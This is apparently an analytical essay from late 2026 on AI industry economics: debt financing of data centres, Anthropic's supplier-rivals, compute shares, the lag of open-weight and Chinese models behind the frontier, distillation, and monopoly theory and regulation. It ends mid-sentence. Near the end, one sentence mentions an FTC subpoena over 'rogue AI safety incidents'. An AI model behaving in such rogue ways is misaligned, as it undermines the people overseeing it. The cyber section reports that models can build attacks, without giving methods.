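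Borrowing terms were already getting worse by the time Epoch published. 董, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information, writes that all four high-yield data-centre bonds sold since July went for less than their face value, compared with three of the previous ten. One of the borrowers, CleanSpark, had to accept 98.5 cents on the dollar, pay 7.875 per cent interest and agree to repay the principal in instalments, even though it was building for Meta, a tenant with an excellent credit rating. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June but only $23 billion in September. A few very large deals can swing a monthly total, so the trend is probably gentler than that comparison suggests.

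In October the strain spread to larger companies. Bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell to distressed levels, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). The cost of insuring against default by Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle rose to levels more typical of borrowers with junk ratings, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). Broadcom's increase matters for Anthropic because a guarantee is only as good as the guarantor's credit. Two months after Epoch published its view, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) argued the opposite.

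Share prices then fell, wiping $2.5 trillion off the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index on 5 November. Four days later, Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some banks were reluctant to finance further deals even with backing from companies such as Anthropic and Google. This matters for Epoch's argument, which relied on strong companies' guarantees to bring lenders in. The report is based on unnamed sources and describes only a few days of nervousness, but market prices point the same way. Over the previous year, the extra interest that investors demanded on ten-year bonds had risen by about half a percentage point for the largest cloud companies, compared with a fifth of a point for financially sound industrial companies outside AI.

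Shareholders were more willing than lenders to provide money. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its indicated range, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that investors had earlier expected $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion.

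So Epoch was right about Anthropic, at least until the end of November, but its conclusion looks weaker for the companies that build for Anthropic. Reuters found the sharpest pullback among specialist chip-rental firms and independent data-centre operators, the kind of borrower that raised the $15.2 billion for Anthropic's buildings. One such firm, Nebius, dropped a planned bond issue and took a $3.5 billion loan secured on its assets instead. If credit stays tight, developers will depend more on their own cash and on suppliers rich enough to build without borrowing much. A new developer would have neither, so expensive credit would concentrate frontier AI further, even if it also slowed the leaders.

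### Suppliers that are also rivals

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each rent compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and sell competing AI products. Forlini reports that Anthropic, in its filing, calls these relationships "multifaceted and complex" and warns investors that the suppliers might put their own needs first in a shortage. Anthropic also warns that they might learn enough about its operations from its use of compute to shape their own strategies.

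Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI, in deals signed between May and October 2026. The first deal included all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 provided more than half of the compute at xAI's two main sites. Epoch AI reported a price of up to $15 billion a year, which may be well above the usual rate. xAI is expanding its second site, so it hasn't given up on Grok, but it evidently expected to earn more by renting chips to a competitor than by using all of them itself.

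Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus its maximum payments to SpaceX, come to about $397 billion, more than two-fifths of its total commitments. Competition regulators have examined such partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers.

The suppliers don't get votes in proportion to their money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the shares held mainly by business partners normally carry no vote, while a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A trust with no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. The suppliers do have influence through their contracts. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding depends on how much capacity Anthropic takes.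 The targets are blacked out in the public copies of the contracts.

Those terms make caution more expensive. A developer that holds back a model for safety testing loses sales while still owing rent, and it could also lose funding if the delay makes it miss a revenue target. A large cash reserve, which Anthropic has, eases the pressure. The contracts can't show how Anthropic would behave under strain, but Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

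Suppliers would also suffer if Anthropic failed. Google expects at least $121.3 billion from it, and Broadcom could owe lenders $29 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. Both have good reason to keep Anthropic in business, which gives it some bargaining power. They also have reason to want its revenue to grow.

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence in two ways. It has written software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single supplier can easily dictate terms. It has also begun to lease equipment for data centres that partners will run for it, under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The leases would make Anthropic less dependent on the cloud companies, but they would commit it to fixed payments to other companies and make it rely more on Broadcom's credit.

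### Who uses the world's AI compute

Despite these large sums, the leading developers used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to an Nvidia H100. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were installed and running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

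Frontier AI's share of compute is harder to estimate at Google and Meta, because both also use AI chips to select content and adverts for users, and Google rents many to other companies. Epoch guesses that each company's frontier laboratory used roughly half of the company's AI compute. Those guesses imply that the five developers together used about 40 per cent of the world's working AI compute. Epoch says only that the share was probably under half, and it warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual data. The 40 per cent excludes chips on which Microsoft and other cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including them might raise the share by up to five percentage points.

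The rest of the compute served smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generators, biology, robotics and recommendation systems. At the end of 2025, it could have supplied at most seven to nine more companies with as much as Anthropic had, if they could outbid those other users. Money therefore explains why there were so few frontier developers better than physical scarcity does, since a newcomer would have needed billions of dollars a year and a compute provider willing to trust it.

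OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total and Meta about a tenth. Ownership is the better measure of whether a few companies could cut others off from AI, while use is the better measure of how many organisations can train a frontier model.

The leaders' share of the world's compute is also growing. In an example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 80 per cent within five. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch considers the two companies the most likely cause.

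Once the leaders had absorbed most of the supply, they couldn't keep up that pace for long, because their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Otherwise the leaders' compute will grow more slowly, and followers will have a better chance of catching up.

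## How far behind cheaper developers are

Estimates of how long followers take to catch up depend on how researchers measure models' abilities. No single test covers everything a model can do, and a test can no longer distinguish between models once most of them score near 100 per cent. The best-documented estimates therefore come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

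### From test scores to months

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a technique borrowed from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. For each model and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks), Epoch assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit all the published scores. It uses no information about who built a model, when they built it or how much compute they used.

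A benchmark's slope determines how well it separates models of similar capability. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch calculates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since then.

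Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shows how a score becomes a number of months:

1. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Epoch gave it 157.3 points.
2. The record had stood at 156.2 since 5 February. On 5 March OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.6.
3. The frontier had therefore passed Kimi K3's level 133 days before the announcement, a lag of 4.4 months.

Kimi K3's true score could plausibly be 2.5 points higher or lower. At 14 points a year, that changes the lag by about two months in either direction, so the estimate depends heavily on how near-ties are treated. In a May 2026 study of open-weight models, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on random resamples of the scores. It counted a follower as level with an earlier leader if the follower scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits. The average lag under this generous rule was four months. It rose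 to six months when Epoch required the follower's central estimate to be higher than the leader's.

### The lag in general ability

Epoch's previous study, from October 2025, found that open-weight models were three months behind on average, a gap of about 7 points. The newer study's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11, so the two results are weak evidence that the gap has widened. Epoch also revises old scores as it adds benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about six points apart in the 2025 data and three in the 2026 data.

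Epoch AI found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. That average is more than twice the three-month lag for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is probably mainly because Epoch used a stricter rule for ties in the Chinese study, counting two models as level only if they were within one point. American and French open-weight models also outscored the best Chinese ones at times in 2023 and 2024.

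The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat the original GPT-4. Models without extended reasoning, which then made up the whole frontier, were improving by about 6 points a year. At that pace, a 7-point gap takes 14 months to close, but at 14 points a year it takes six months. The lag in months can therefore shrink when the leaders speed up, even if followers remain equally far behind in ability.

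"Chinese" and "open-weight" are also poor stand-ins for "cheap", because Alibaba and Amazon, both large companies, release open-weight models. It is better to compare individual developers. The table applies the Kimi K3 calculation to Epoch's scores for models released between June and early August 2026.

| Developer | Model | Score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 months |
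| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 7 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 8 months |
| MiniMax | M3 | 147.8 | 10 months |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 14 months |

Most of these lag estimates could be off by about two months, and MiniMax's could be off by more. Even so, Z.ai and MiniMax were within a year of the frontier, although their yearly R&D compute had recently cost less than a twentieth of OpenAI's. xAI and Meta had far more compute than either company but were no closer to the frontier than Z.ai.

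The newest figures use another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier models were between 71 (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind at release, with no clear trend.

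The estimated lag can depend more on the index than on the model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Raschka, using the company's Progress Index, put the same model 95 days behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was evidently close to the frontier in everyday coding and further behind in other work.

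### The lag in cyber skills

Dangerous skills may spread faster or slower than general ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that in October 2026 it matched the closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, of six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) scores GLM-5.3 at 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). The leading models had reached 171 by then. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

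The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

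AISI's estimate of four to seven months and Epoch's of six to seven use different end dates, so they don't necessarily conflict. AISI counts to the follower's release of its model, whereas Epoch counted to October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Counted to that date, the model was about four to five months behind on Epoch's scale.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large gains in cyber skills. AISI warned that its four-month result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". But by September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks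 on its own, as Mythos Preview could.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but an independent experiment supports Anthropic's finding. When software makers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. It still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber scale.

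### Why following costs less

A follower saves money partly by knowing which ideas are worth pursuing. OpenAI showed with o1-preview in September 2024 that extended reasoning brings a large gain, but it kept the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 beat o1-preview on Epoch's index. DeepSeek had to work out a method, but OpenAI had already taken the risk of funding research that might not have been worth the money. DeepSeek then published its method and the model's parameters, which spared later followers much of that work.

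Open-weight models also let a follower skip pre-training, usually the largest part of a final training run. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence with no regional limits. The company says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model and that all its improvements came from post-training. Another developer could download GLM-5.2 and start from the same point.

Followers also benefit from better algorithms and chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, estimated the rate of algorithmic improvement from benchmark scores and got results consistent with earlier work. But efficiency gains alone can't explain how little compute some followers needed to catch up. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, while GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. GPT-5 scored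 less than two points higher. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute two- to sixfold a year, they would account for only a 1.4- to 2.3-fold reduction over that period.

That leaves a factor of five to eight to explain. Part of it may be error, since Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. OpenAI may also have used compute less efficiently than it could have. The other likely explanations are that benchmarks overstate Kimi K2.5's abilities and that Moonshot learned from stronger models.

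### Distillation

In its simplest form, distillation takes three steps:

1. The follower sends a stronger model a large number of questions, often through ordinary paid accounts.
2. It collects the answers, including any worked reasoning, and discards the poor ones.
3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

A follower can also use the stronger model to grade answers from its own model, then use the grades as rewards. In both cases, the follower avoids paying experts to write or grade the material.

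In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. It also said that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't inspect its account records.

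The disclosure doesn't show how much the three companies gained. If each exchange held 1,000 fragments of text, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion fragments, whereas pre-training uses trillions. Distillation on that scale could not replace pre-training, but it could supply a lot of good post-training data. scaling01 points out that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could training aimed at well-known benchmarks or the fact that catching up is easier than exploring.

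### Who gains from better algorithms

Leaders benefit from better algorithms too. Followers gain as much in proportion only if a new method works equally well at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the period's main innovations from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Further experiments traced much of the difference to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. The team concluded that small models had gained far less from better algorithms than researchers had assumed.

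Suppose, for example, that loss falls with compute to the power 0.05 under an old method and 0.06 under a new one, and that the two methods perform equally at some small compute budget. At 1,000 times that budget, the old method would need about four times as much compute to match the new one. At a million times, it would need about 16 times as much. The same published idea would then help richer developers more.

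This disadvantage is greatest for universities and very small companies. Moonshot and Z.ai train at a scale much closer to the frontier than to a laboratory experiment, and many of the other innovations that Gundlach's team tested depended little on scale. Efficiency gains can therefore help second-tier developers keep up without bringing the frontier within reach of everyone else.

### Training on scattered computers

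Developers without a large data centre could try to combine many small ones. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Decentralised training reduces this traffic because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sending a summary of the changes. The system then averages the summaries from all the sites.

Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1 in this way in 2024, using machines on several continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10²² operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released four months earlier, took more than 600 times as many.

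INTELLECT-1 scored 100 on Epoch's index when the record was almost 137. Meta's LLaMA-65B had scored higher in February 2023, so the lag was at least 21 months. INTELLECT-1's small training budget probably explains much of the lag. Llama 3.1 8B is slightly smaller but was trained with about 20 times as much compute, and it scored 115.

INTELLECT-1 showed that scattered machines can train a working model, though not necessarily a competitive one. Later projects have trained larger models this way, but even a run with ten times INTELLECT-1's compute would use less than a hundredth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

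### Why the true lag may be longer

Epoch thinks its four-month figure may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Their developers may be training more aggressively for the public tests. Mantell and Stewart describe another Epoch experiment, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those. The experiment included only one attempt per task, so the results are suggestive at most.

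Developers can also choose tests that suit them. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 covered vision or agent tasks and that none covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks.

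Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no fixed set of benchmarks can measure the gap over its whole history, because each benchmark is useful only for a particular period. On an old benchmark, leaders and followers may all score near 100 per cent and look equal.

Some errors make followers look worse than they are. AISI didn't tune its setup to get the most out of open-weight models, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field.

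All these lags are measured from the day a leader releases a model, which may be long after it was ready. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Followers also test models privately before release, so the true lag differs from the measured one only by the difference between the two delays. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing by American developers could add another month to the lag.

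A follower with an equally good model may still be unable to run as many copies. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Lower running costs partly make up for this. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid about $15 each for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated about $6 each for GLM-5.2.

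### What it takes to lead

Thirteen models set a record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174. All three companies have access to computing capacity worth many billions of dollars, and no developer with a small budget has set a record in that time.

Leading therefore seems to require very large funds, but they aren't sufficient. xAI, Meta and Amazon have all spent heavily without catching the leaders. Despite its compute, Google fell back after February 2026 and didn't come close to the frontier again until October. These comparisons can't separate the effect of money from the effects of staff, good decisions or, for Chinese developers, limits on buying chips.

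### What it takes to follow

A skilled team with a few hundred million dollars a year and access to chips has been able to stay roughly five to ten months behind the frontier. It also needs more advanced developers to learn from, through published methods, open weights and distillation, which all depend on other companies' choices. A sudden advance at the frontier may take longer to copy than the average lag suggests.

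In July 2026 scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's general score at 161 and predicted that a Chinese model would match it 11 months after its April release, or after about nine months if Moonshot or Z.ai kept to its own trend. Moonshot may have taken only about seven months. In November its Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which has 166 points on Epoch's scale, on the index that Raschka used. However, models that match on one index may not match on another.

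Year-old models may be enough for some safety research, but a developer that trails the leaders is poorly placed to find new dangers early, because it gets a model with those dangers only after a leader has built one.

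## Economic theory on whether a few firms will dominate

Economic theory gives one reason to expect only a few leading AI firms, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and another to expect that their number could fall to one. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, usually because fixed costs are high. Water supply is the textbook case, since laying a second set of pipes under every street would cost a great deal without supplying any more water.

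### The case for concentration

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, applied this idea to large general-purpose models. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. Adapting the model for a particular job costs much less, and answering one more question costs very little. The developer with the most customers can therefore achieve the lowest training cost per customer. It can also enter new industries cheaply, because the same model can plan holidays and find errors in code. A second developer that trains an equivalent model duplicates the expense.

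Newcomers also have to compete for inputs that the leaders already hold. Few companies make the chips, and cloud companies tie up computing capacity in exclusive or preferential contracts. Large technology companies control emails, searches and videos, which become more valuable for training models as public text runs out. Most of the engineers who can build frontier models work for the leaders, and new engineers take years to learn how. The leaders have also begun to keep their methods secret.

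All these barriers are lower behind the frontier, where developers need fewer chips and can choose from more engineers. Vipra and Korinek therefore predicted that one or a few firms would supply the best models and that the rest would compete intensely. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the research organisation RAND also saw features of a natural monopoly in this market.

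Vipra and Korinek were particularly worried about downstream markets, where other companies build products on a model. A developer that sells its model to a hundred makers of accounting software could launch its own accounting software, then charge those competitors more for the model or cut them off. OpenAI had already let a few companies build on GPT-4 before their competitors could. One of them was the payments company Stripe, in which Altman had invested.

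### A worked example of average cost

The cost argument fits in one line:

average cost per customer = F / q + v

Suppose each developer spends $10 billion a year on developing models and $20 a year on serving each customer, and the market has 100 million customers. A single developer serving all of them has an average yearly cost of $120 per customer, of which $100 is for development. If four developers share the market equally, each has 25 million customers and an average cost of $420. Whichever of them gains customers first lowers its average cost, so it can undercut the others and gain more. This may continue until only one is left.

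The table shows the same calculation for a market ten times as large, and then for a serving cost of $200. The higher serving cost is more representative of current reasoning models, which are more expensive to run.

| Customers in the market | Cost of serving one | Average cost, one developer | Average cost, four developers | Extra cost of having four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $20 | $120 | $420 | 250% |
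| 1 billion | $20 | $30 | $60 | 100% |
| 100 million | $200 | $300 | $600 | 100% |
| 1 billion | $200 | $210 | $240 | 14% |

It is always cheapest for one developer to serve the whole market, but the saving nearly disappears when the market is large and serving customers is expensive. Many customers would pay 14 per cent more for a choice of suppliers, or for a model that suits their work better.

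The example holds development spending constant, which real developers don't do. If each responded to the larger market by spending $100 billion a year instead of $10 billion, average costs in the last row would return to $300 and $600. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a revision of their earlier paper, Korinek and Vipra write that rising development costs reduce the number of firms a market of a given size can support, while market growth increases it. They couldn't tell whether costs or the market would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue has since grown much faster than Epoch estimates training costs have. One successful company isn't the whole market, but the comparison provides no evidence that the number of developers the market can support is shrinking.

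Developers must also charge more than the cost of service to recover their development costs. In the last row, four developers need at least $40 a year from each customer on top of the $200. If their models were interchangeable, each would keep cutting its price to win customers until the $40 was gone. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to that point in November 2024, when the leading developers' prices reportedly barely covered their running costs. Intense price competition can therefore lead to a monopoly if it drives out every developer that can't afford years of losses.

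### What has happened since 2023

Vipra and Korinek wrote their first paper when GPT-4 had a clear lead. Fourteen months later, they counted 16 developers whose models beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers. OpenAI's best model had an expected win rate of only 55 per cent against Google's. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and Vipra and Korinek took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

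Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the index for the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to nearly five. The lower figure is still above 1,800, the threshold above which American regulators call a market highly concentrated.

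Three forces could explain the change: models lose their value quickly, customers can switch providers, and followers copy leaders. Each has turned out to be real, but either weaker than it first appears or more likely to have opposing effects.

Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new model took the lead on Epoch's index about every seven weeks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models, and found that older versions lose share within each application. But a customer who replaces an old Claude model with a new one is still Anthropic's customer. Rapid turnover stops a developer from relying on one successful model for long, but it also forces every developer to pay the fixed cost repeatedly, which favours those with the most money.

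The evidence on switching between companies also comes largely from OpenRouter. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of its traffic between May and September 2025, although they cost $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of text), compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers handled only 23 per cent (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026), though the amount of traffic they handled was still growing.

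Traffic exaggerates the leaders' loss, however. If those 2025 prices still applied and all the remaining traffic went to models at the open price, the four developers would collect about 70 per cent of the money. OpenRouter also attracts customers who want to be able to switch developers. Its figures exclude developers' own products, such as ChatGPT, and large companies with negotiated contracts, which tend to switch more slowly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most firms concentrate their use on one model, even on business platforms that offer many. They interpret the use of several models as experimentation more than a lasting habit.

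Copying leading models has worked better than Vipra and Korinek expected. In 2023 they cited experiments in which small models trained on ChatGPT's answers matched it on general questions but lacked its breadth. Skilled followers have since stayed within about five to ten months of the frontier, and Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of the same ability.

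A leader can still charge for what followers haven't copied yet. Du found that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years and that of the middle class every 1.55 years, but the price of flagship models shows no steady decline. Models that reason at length cost 31.5 times as much as others on average. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, likewise found that price differences alone have little effect on demand and that closed models are still used for the most valuable work. In the economic model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, a developer facing a cheap open competitor keeps its high-paying users and lowers prices mainly for those in the middle.

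The forecast of intense competition behind the frontier has held up well. High costs have kept the number of frontier developers small, but none has a monopoly yet.

### How one firm could still pull ahead

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the early internet platforms, where many entrants lost money for years before a shake-out left one or a few survivors with large profits. Users gathered on one platform partly because each new user made it more useful to the others. That effect is weak in AI, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. Conversations with users supply training data, but other sources matter more. A developer with less data can catch up if each extra batch improves a model less than the last.

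AI has a feedback loop that platforms lacked. The developer with the best model can use it to write code and do research for the next one, while competitors work with weaker models. If that advantage grows faster than progress gets harder, the leader pulls further ahead and price competition from the others stops mattering. Epoch has measured small changes in how far followers trail the frontier, but these are not enough to tell whether the leader has begun to pull away. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring leaders to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools, though they add that safety concerns may rule this out for dangerous models.

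Independent developers can also disappear without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its founders, and signed a $650 million licensing deal with the company. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for these deals.

Companies further up the supply chain may have more lasting power than any developer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the HHI to each layer of the industry. It found that models are the least concentrated layer and that concentration rises at each step towards chips and minerals. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, scores 4,174 because only three firms make it. Competition among developers does little to reduce these suppliers' profits or bargaining power.

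### What regulators found about cloud partnerships

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and may have helped secure his return. The CMA can review such a deal only if one company gains a new level of control over another, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it.

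In March 2025 the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, partly because Microsoft had just loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership, but it stressed that this was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise". It also opened reviews of four other partnerships, including Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, according to the law firm Weil.

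*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had the power to demand confidential documents. The cloud companies received large stakes, shares of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to exclude competitors. The developers received cheaper compute, but had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. If an investor puts in $4 billion and gets $3 billion back as cloud sales, it risks less than the full $4 billion, and competing clouds lose a customer.

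FTC staff identified three risks. Cloud companies might favour their partners when compute or engineers are scarce, contracts and technical differences might stop developers from switching cloud providers, and cloud companies might use what they learn to build competing models. The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and their documents ended in September 2024. Anthropic's filing shows that it shares the concern about what its suppliers might learn, but the company is not locked in to a single cloud provider.

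Regulators have since focused mostly on issues other than the partnerships. In July 2025 the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the regulator consider special rules for Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud providers. On 31 March 2026 the CMA decided not to pursue this for now. It accepted non-binding promises from both companies to make moving data between clouds cheaper and easier, as Tech Policy Press reports, and chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead. That investigation is relevant to the downstream concern because it includes Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, according to National Technology News' *CMA launches investigation into Microsoft software while AWS avoids designation*. In the United States, the FTC demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over safety incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas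 OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

### Regulating developers like utilities

Vipra and Korinek argued that governments should keep the market open to newcomers and also regulate frontier developers somewhat like electricity companies. Their menu includes:

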